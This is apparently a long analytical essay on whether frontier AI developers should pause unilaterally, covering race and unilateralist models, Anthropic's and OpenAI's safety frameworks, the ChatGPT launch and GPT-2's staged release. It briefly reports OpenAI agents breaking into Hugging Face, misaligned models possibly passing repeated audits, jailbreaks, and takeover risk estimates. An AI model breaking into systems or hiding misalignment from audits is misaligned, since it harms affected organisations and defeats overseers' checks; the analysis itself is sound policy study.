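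These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, though researchers do publish guesses. According to an AI-generated abstract of *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover range from 7 percent, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort. He is a single forecaster, and his scenarios vary governments' political will as well as companies' conduct. Still, he takes the technical problem seriously and thinks that what people do about it could change the risk about tenfold.

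### Knowing when to stop

The gap between 2 percent and 16 percent supports a good objection. A company can refuse a dangerous system only if it recognizes the danger, and recognizing it requires some of the science that is still missing.

Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, quoted in *How I think developers of frontier AI systems and regulators*, described a range of possibilities, from alignment being very easy to its being impossible. If it is impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI. But Anthropic warned that a world where alignment is impossible might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A company might therefore see no reason to stop before then.

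One reply is that it takes less knowledge to see that protections are inadequate than to build adequate ones. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, saw a chance of more than 10 percent that AI would transform the world within a few years. He thought adequate protection in that time was unrealistic, because information security alone could take years to build up and nobody could say when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would come. Similarly, a company's leaders can learn from their own chief scientist that no satisfactory theory of generalization exists, and decide not to go further without one.

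This answers the claim that a company can't know it is unprepared, but it is a very blunt rule for making decisions. Developers didn't fully understand their earlier models either, and those models didn't cause a catastrophe. A company that stopped whenever its understanding was incomplete would have stopped long ago. Carlsmith also warns against demanding something like formal proof before lifting a restriction, because delay has its own dangers. The company needs a way to tell ordinary gaps in its knowledge from those that could be fatal.

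A company could also learn from its own failures. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed auditing a model for misalignment several times during its development, using many methods at once. If they found warning signs, they would look for the likely cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again until the model seemed well aligned, as best they could tell. If they kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment didn't seem tractable.

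A company can act on consistent failure without a theory of alignment. The danger is that it keeps trying until something passes. If every attempt produces a misaligned model and an audit catches each one 90 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passes in ten independent attempts is about 65 percent. The real odds would differ, because the researchers would use several methods and learn from each failure. But somebody has to count nine failures as evidence against the tenth model when it passes, and everyone involved would prefer to celebrate. Arnold similarly wrote that it is especially hard to notice things that would force people to abandon a major plan.

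The objection is therefore partly right. Without better science, a company's refusals will be crude, and it may reject the wrong systems. If a dangerous system gives no warning, a company can avoid it only by having decided beforehand to stop before that point. When there are warnings, whether anyone acts on them depends largely on the company's culture.

### What the company does with the time

A pause may also just delay a catastrophe, if a company waits a year and then builds the same system with the same knowledge.

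Amodei used to find this objection convincing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now says the models are an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. On this account, the case for restraint does depend on science, because most of the benefit of waiting comes from the research.

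Carlsmith weighed the benefits of delay against its harms. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumed a further 0.1 percent annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he calculated that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by about 0.1 percentage points, for people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, or about 1 point, for those who care mainly about the lives of people now alive. He thinks research could easily lower the risk that much each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. This is a good answer to the worry about wasted time, but his calculation assumes an ideal world in which every developer stops and restarts together.

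When others don't stop, a company has two options, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead and dropping out. A company that is ahead can use its lead for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. The abstract of Greenblatt's plans puts a leading company's lead at two to nine months. A company that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and share the results, but the companies that remain still pose the danger it wanted to avoid. A contributor to the debate around *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argued that advocates can't assume a stopgap pause will grow into a global one, and that a pause that doesn't may be worse than none.

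Carlsmith replies that others may also have reason to wait. In his hypothetical example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country gets there first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush. If it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each side's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible willingness to stop can be useful even to a developer that wouldn't stop alone. Mutual restraint can therefore be rational, but Carlsmith acknowledges that a rival who doesn't believe in the risks may rush regardless.

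## The case that one developer's restraint changes little

If rivals will rush regardless, competition settles whether the world gets a dangerous system, and a company's culture affects only who builds it.

### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple version of this argument. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses how careful to be, from *s* = 0 (no precautions) to *s* = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

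A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins one race in *n*. If one team shaves a sliver off its safety, its chance of winning rises by that sliver divided by *µ*, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also loses that sliver of safety in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

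*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With five teams, full enmity and *µ* = 2, so that ability can vary twice as much as caution, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If one team switches to complete safety while the other four carry on as before, its chance of winning drops from 20 percent to about 3 percent, but the chance of disaster falls only to about 58 percent. If all five switched, the chance of disaster would be zero.

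Teams that know more about one another usually make the race more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster from the paper's formulas, still with *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

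A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions, because that is its best hope of winning. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level rises in proportion to its lead over the second team, up to full safety, and is just low enough that the second team can't gain by taking more risks. A winner with a small lead therefore takes few precautions.

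There are exceptions. Adding teams makes the race safer if ability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each know only its own when ability matters little and enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

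The model fits the present situation imperfectly. Its teams can choose how careful to be, but they can't decline to build. A team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed, contrary to the science-first view. Teams also choose only once, whereas real developers release one AI model after another and can respond to a rival's restraint. A company's culture might still affect *e*, since a company whose staff would be glad to see a careful rival succeed has less reason to cut corners. As the table shows, lower enmity helps a great deal when all the teams share it.

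### Five developers who all mean well

One company's restraint can fail to prevent a bad outcome even if nobody is trying to win a race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined several people who can each take some action on behalf of everyone. They all want what is best for the world, but each estimates the action's value separately, with some error. A harmful action will happen if even one person overestimates its value enough to take it, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

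If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five developers who judge independently and a 20 percent chance for each, this is

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, or about 67 percent.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of going ahead, so the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. If one of them becomes so careful that it would never go ahead, that chance falls to 59 percent. If all five halve their own chance to 10 percent, it falls to 41 percent.

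One of the paper's examples involves an arms race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether his original decision was a mistake.

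The 67 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently. AI developers see much of the same evidence, so their mistakes probably tend to coincide, which makes it less likely that at least one goes ahead. If all five always made the same decision, the figure would be 20 percent. But developers also watch one another, and one company's decision to proceed may push the rest to follow.

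A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what would probably be true if it were the only one in favor. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, in a simple case with two decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least 0.54 times the typical size of its errors. With four, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also disputes that the curse afflicts every group whose members can act alone. But a developer that corrects for the curse can't do so for a rival that doesn't.

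Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disagrees with them and notes that they concede the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle.

The same arithmetic makes a joint pause harder to achieve, because a single refusal defeats a plan that needs everyone to take part. If each of the five developers independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all five agree is only about 33 percent.

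### How Anthropic's promise to pause fared

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The company dropped that commitment in version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of a TIME report. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Futurism reported. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes him doubting that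 unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic would do regardless of other developers, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry.

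Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which are roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
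- **Its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds their efforts.

The promise about being ahead closely resembles the race model with public information, in which the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. The promise about being ahead also doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are, because it then has no clear evidence of a lead. Anthropic kept the same reasoning in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

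Besides competition, Anthropic said it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Anthropic also said that some safeguards were beyond any single company, citing a report by the research organization RAND that concluded that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible."

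Holden Karnofsky, who defended policies of this kind in 2023, now works at Anthropic and takes significant responsibility for the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He also thought the old promise distorted risk assessment. Staff would have been under constant pressure to argue that a model was below a threshold, or that its safeguards were good enough, because the alternative was so damaging.

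A company that relies on a written rule to make it stop has a serious problem, because the people who judge whether a model is dangerous know that saying yes will trigger the rule. Removing the automatic consequence may make their reports more honest, but it also makes it easier for the company to read an alarming report and carry on.

Some readers of Karnofsky's post were angry. One argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He added that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones, but he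 accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarized the change as Anthropic no longer committing to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. That is a little harsher than the policy itself, which keeps some protections whatever rivals do, but it is accurate about the promise to stop. The company best known for caution withdrew that promise before keeping it required much sacrifice, which is strong evidence for the competitive view. Still, the choice was Anthropic's. Its leaders judged that pausing alone would do more harm than good, and leaders who judged their rivals differently might have kept the promise.

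### OpenAI's competitor clause

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its safety requirements after a rival's release ("we may adjust our requirements"), as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported. Critics of the new framework, published in April 2025, singled out this clause, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse when a rival gets close. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, which prevents the two companies from undercutting each other in turn. But the least careful developer still determines how far standards can fall. The clause dates from April 2025 and may no longer stand after OpenAI's security incidents of 2026.

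### Whether good practice spreads

Anthropic had hoped other companies would copy its policy, and to some extent they did. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies added similar filters against bioweapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

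In these examples, the practices that spread required relatively little sacrifice. Publishing a framework or filtering out questions about pathogens doesn't stop a company from training its next model. Anthropic also hoped that its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act together, but acknowledges that this largely didn't happen. Karnofsky concludes that lawmakers are much more willing to require what developers already do. If so, a company that goes first can influence the law, but mainly through precautions that its rivals can adopt without giving up much.

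Retreats from commitments may spread too. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Amodei regards recruitment as a way of spreading good practice, but Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone, its competitors would probably find it easier to hire people and raise money.

### What a pause by Anthropic alone would do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism to coordinate a global pause. Anthropic said it couldn't pause alone because less cautious developers would continue. The claim set off a debate on an online forum about whether it was true.

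One contributor proposed that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this and invite other companies to join. The contributor argued that rivals were unlikely to catch up much in that time, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said they would stop if others did. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, had also made governments take notice. In Germany, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency had called for a national AI safety institute.

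Opponents replied that the value of a lone pause depends on whether it makes a global one more likely. One thought it would make a global pause less likely, because Anthropic could make the gesture only once and it probably wouldn't set off a wider halt. In this opponent's view, the company would do better to keep its customers, talented staff and influence with governments. Another contributor thought a pause would work better later, once more researchers at other companies were worried about alignment. Others thought the Mythos decision had been persuasive because the danger was specific and people could partly fix it. They thought that stopping over a general fear of losing control, then restarting without much progress, might be much less persuasive.

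The contributor who proposed the pause answered that nobody will know exactly how people might lose control of an AI until it is too late. They also doubted that it helps for Anthropic to stay ahead, arguing that if smarter AI can easily solve alignment, any leading company will use it to do so, since none of them wants to lose control, and that if alignment is really hard, Anthropic will fail like everyone else. This argument leaves out the possibility that alignment is hard but a very careful company could achieve it, in which case it matters a good deal who is ahead.

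Karnofsky agreed that a lone pause could show that a company was serious, but thought it would also make a government-imposed slowdown less likely. He argued that a government is more likely to impose one if the other companies don't expect to win without it, and that those companies become more confident when a competitor stops. He compared the leading company to a player who can credibly offer a draw. He thought that a company that paused alone under current political conditions would simply look deluded. He didn't rule out a lone pause in the future, but doubted that anyone could specify in advance exactly when it would be right.

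Karnofsky also rejected the popular description of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by rushing whatever the others do. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier don't want a collective slowdown at all and would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Axios used the term for the situation of more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow AI development, citing "intense competitive pressure."

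Much of the disagreement is therefore about what rivals want. If they would hold back once they trusted others to do so, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries, a visible pause could lead them to pause too. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need an enforceable agreement. If they want to win, a pause helps them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 pauses were too short and too limited to show which description is right.

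### Harm from a company's own models

The race model and the unilateralist's curse both concern a single decisive event, such as the first powerful AI or the first reckless decision, but many harms don't come from such an event. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, and nothing other companies did made the break-in unavoidable.

Suppose that five companies each have a 20 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, so that the world can expect one such accident a year on average. If one company eliminates its own risk, the expected number falls by 0.2, whatever the others do. A company's restraint therefore prevents all the accidents that it alone would cause, but it only slightly reduces the risk of an irreversible catastrophe that any of the five could cause.

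If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a company's safeguards may do little against misuse, because a criminal it refuses can use the rival's model instead. The safeguards do more against accidents, because every additional system that could escape its limits adds to the danger.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company can justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers already pose similar risks, but it must then explain the comparison in a published risk report and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

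## How OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT in November 2022

In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation. Anthropic and Google kept theirs from the general public until after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, then released them by the end of March 2023. OpenAI doesn't seem to have thought it was making a momentous choice.

### An old model and a two-week deadline

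OpenAI didn't need a new pretraining run for ChatGPT because it had finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 models in early 2022. It then used nearly the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions (OpenAI, 2022). People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned from them. Trainers then ranked several possible answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and rewarded the chatbot for answers that scored well.

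The only large decision left was whether to release the chatbot, and OpenAI wavered. Forbes reported that the company nearly didn't launch it, and its president, Greg Brockman, told the magazine that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Forbes, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialized tools, then changed their minds in November.

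In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, an early 2023 New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times. This confused some of them, because they had spent the year working toward GPT-4 and expected to launch chatbots with it. The company's leaders worried that a rival might release a chatbot first, and hoped that feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one.

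Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in The Atlantic that the rival people had in mind was Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. Some employees were uneasy about the rush because the company was still developing its tools for tracking how people used its models. Others thought OpenAI had already tested GPT-3.5 enough. The company's leaders gave the order, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, oversaw the chatbot's development and release, according to the venture capital firm a16z.

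### Why it was a "research preview"

In early 2023, four people who worked on ChatGPT described the launch to Heaven (2023) for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. They talked about feedback and did not mention rivals. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the company saw the chatbot as a "research preview," a more polished version of a two-year-old technology that would improve as the public found its flaws. Liam Fedus, a scientist, said the team didn't want to oversell it as a fundamental advance. On launch day, Altman called it "an early demo."

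This was a fair description of the technology, but it also influenced how the team judged the risk. Agarwal recalled that ChatGPT produced some unwanted outputs in testing, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 already produced. She said, "So in terms of risk, as a research preview, it felt fine."

Before the launch, OpenAI's employees and outside groups tried to break the model, and trusted users had early access. Beta testers had tried earlier versions for a few months. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the biggest concern was that the model made things up. But InstructGPT and other language models were already available, so the team thought ChatGPT would be "good to go" if it was more factual and safer than they were. He said "our limited evaluations" suggested it was slightly better on both counts. The company did not raise its standard for the launch because the team felt that the bar for earlier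 models was high enough. GPT-4, by contrast, went through months of testing before its release.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged that ChatGPT would still sometimes give plausible nonsense or respond to harmful instructions, and that its filter would miss some unsafe content. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, thought it was very hard to foresee a system's real safety problems before people used it, so the company put much of its effort into watching for problems and responding to them.

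That is a reasonable way to deal with jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. When staff found a jailbreak, they added it to the data for training and testing later models. This approach works much less well for consequences that OpenAI couldn't undo by updating the model, such as a rival's decision to hurry.

### What staff expected, and the first weeks

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the reaction ChatGPT got. Khaleej Times reported that some employees thought a chatbot built on an old model might seem boring. They also had recent reasons for doubt, as Meta's BlenderBot had flopped and Meta had withdrawn another model, Galactica, after three days. Fedus was a little more hopeful because the private beta had gone well, and Schulman expected the chatbot to gain a following, but a much smaller one than it did.

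Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, didn't realize the launch had happened, according to the Atlantic article, which Willison (2023) quotes. Some who did know bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the company's servers were ready for the same number. Brockman announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days.

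MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cited estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January, while two people familiar with the figures told the New York Times that it had more than 30 million after two months. Either number was hundreds of times the highest bet. The service often ran out of computing power, and users soon found ways to make it write malware for stealing credit card numbers. Leike said he and his colleagues didn't know why it had spread so fast.

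The episode is a reason to doubt the forecasts that go/no-go decisions depend on. The people betting knew the model as well as anyone did, but they misjudged how the public would respond to it, and more testing of the model would not have corrected that mistake.

### What the board knew

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time and had the power to dismiss Altman. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher then on the board, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the directors about the launch beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said.

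Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’* reported that she gave this as one example of why she and other directors voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board. She also made the more serious accusation that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which she said made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that in some cases he had lied to the board outright.

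Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded for OpenAI. He said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject, Silicon UK reported. According to Taylor, outside reviewers had concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development did not cause Altman's dismissal, and more than 95 percent of employees had asked for his return. These points do not address whether the directors knew about ChatGPT. Altman said, "I disagree with her recollection of events," according to SHOOTonline.

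Toner repeated her account under oath in May 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She was testifying in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that she and the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis said it was the first concern she had raised internally about Altman.

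Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also can't have meant the entire board, because Altman and Brockman were on it. The jury rejected Musk's suit, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but the case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle who knew about the launch. Still, two directors have said the same thing in court, and OpenAI's public replies don't include evidence that anyone told them. The directors from outside the company probably didn't know.

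A defender of Altman could say that a board doesn't need to hear about every demo. If the company expected a modest research preview, leaving it off the agenda might have been an ordinary judgment. How ordinary it was depends on what else the directors heard about and whether they had asked to hear about new products. But a board can't question management's forecast if management uses that forecast to decide what to tell the board.

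Telling the directors might not have changed anything, however. Management would presumably have described a free demo of a model that programmers had been using for months, and most boards would have approved that. Toner drew a broader lesson in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, where she said the episode showed how quickly these companies make decisions because of competitive pressure.

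### The chatbots that Anthropic and Google held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to deploy Claude once Claude was closer to the best publicly available models. Anthropic opened Claude to customers that same month.

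This is the company's own account, written afterwards, and Anthropic was then a small company without a consumer business, so caution may not have been its only reason. But by delaying, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Toner and two co-authors made this point in a 2023 paper on costly signals, which are actions that show sincerity because they require a sacrifice an insincere company wouldn't want to make. They contrasted Anthropic's delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. The paper angered Altman, according to Toner.

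Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the arrival of popular chatbots by some months, but it did not reassure OpenAI. If The Atlantic's reporting is right, OpenAI hurried partly because of rumors that Anthropic was building a chatbot, which Anthropic had already built but was choosing not to release. OpenAI's leaders could hear about the chatbot more easily than about the intention to hold it back. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, restraint helps because each side can see the other's, but Anthropic told the public about its decision only after the race had begun.

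Google announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 and let small groups of people try limited versions in 2022. Its documented reasons for not releasing the model more widely mostly concern its reputation. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was therefore moving more conservatively. People expect a search company's answers to be true. Agarwal noted that a single factual mistake became a big issue for Google and Microsoft because their chatbots were meant to work as search engines.

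After ChatGPT's launch, waiting could embarrass companies too. By February 2023, Google was "fast-tracking" LaMDA, according to MIT Technology Review. That month it announced Bard, a chatbot based on the model, and in March it opened Bard to the public as an experiment. Toner told SRF that companies such as Google skipped internal safety procedures to release a similar product quickly. Bloomberg reported in April that a manager had overruled staff reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. The manager said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

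Competition, rather than any improvement in the model's safety, explains why Google changed its plan so suddenly between November and March. Concern for its reputation had kept Google from releasing a chatbot that made things up, but the same concern gave it a reason to release one when it seemed to be falling behind. Anthropic had said it was holding Claude back to avoid pushing the frontier forward, and that reason also stopped applying once OpenAI had pushed the frontier forward itself.

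### The defense that the model was already public

The best argument for OpenAI's decision is that ChatGPT gave people little they didn't already have. According to Leike, OpenAI had offered the same basic models for almost a year through an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers use a model in their own software. Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks didn't differ much from the earlier models'. Staff at rival companies also pointed out, with some annoyance, that the technology wasn't new.

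This argument is sound for skilled criminals, because anyone who could write a little code could have misused GPT-3.5 before November. If OpenAI had withheld ChatGPT for fear of what the model could do, it would have had to explain why it was still selling access to the model.

The argument is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 conversations and ChatGPT in one of every 2,000. By the team's standard, ChatGPT is better and can be released. But if it has 100 times as many conversations as the older model, it gives 50 times as many harmful answers. The team compared the models answer by answer, which was natural if it expected a small audience.

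The argument also doesn't account for the effect on other companies. Rival researchers had known about GPT-3.5 for months, but their employers hadn't rushed out chatbots. Those employers learned from ChatGPT that tens of millions of people wanted one. Nobody knew this before the launch, so comparing ChatGPT with the API could not have revealed it.

It is harder to say whether the launch was a mistake. OpenAI learned how people attack a chatbot while the model was still too weak to do catastrophic harm, as it had intended by releasing early. Anthropic and Google had similar systems, so some company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long anyway. But Toner describes what followed as a race to the bottom, and companies can't easily recover the time they might have spent preparing more carefully.

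### Nothing required a decision

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a year after the launch, but having it earlier probably would not have changed the decision. ChatGPT's abilities were not new, and even under the 2025 version, OpenAI would have had no reason to stop a model as weak as GPT-3.5. That version also does not track the harm of starting a race among developers.

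No one could have settled whether to launch with technical evidence. Employees who opposed the launch had no experiment to show that Google would change its plans in response, and those in favor had only limited evaluations and a comparison with older models, which fell well short of proving that the launch would do no harm. The company went ahead because its leaders wanted to and no one had to justify the decision.

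A stronger safety culture might still have made a difference. Someone could have asked what would happen if the demo were a great success. A limit on sign-ups would have been a simple precaution, and OpenAI had used waiting lists for earlier products. The safety staff who missed the launch could not have raised the question, and it's unclear how much weight the uneasy employees' concerns received. With a rumored rival and a two-week deadline, leaders had little reason to look for objections.

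A formal checkpoint would have helped only if OpenAI had put the launch through it. The company set up an internal safety board to review new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati, in her testimony for the Musk trial, said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass that board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no.

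## Models withheld or released in stages for fear of misuse, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI had been far slower to release GPT-2, a much weaker model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The release took nine months in 2019 because OpenAI feared people would misuse the largest version. Several developers have since withheld models, or some of their models' abilities, for similar reasons. They worried mostly about forgers, fraudsters and hackers, whereas the science-first view is mainly about what a model might do without such a person directing it.

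### GPT-2 and its four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI had made it in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but published only the smallest at the time. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger models generally wrote better, so the company feared they would also be more useful to abusers.

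OpenAI had little evidence for this. It thought GPT-2 could make disinformation campaigns cheaper, but Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, admitted that the company had been unsure how to characterize the risk. The company began to call its approach a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review. The table shows the four stages and how credible people rated each version's writing in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

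| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Cornell was one of four research partners that OpenAI allowed to study the unreleased versions of GPT-2. In an early experiment, the researchers had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article 20 times and picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 percent of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75 percent, statistically similar to real Times articles. Because hand-picking makes a model look better, the researchers repeated the work with a fully automated process, which is closer to how a spammer would use the model. Some readers noticed mistakes in the stories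 but explained them away because the stories seemed plausible.

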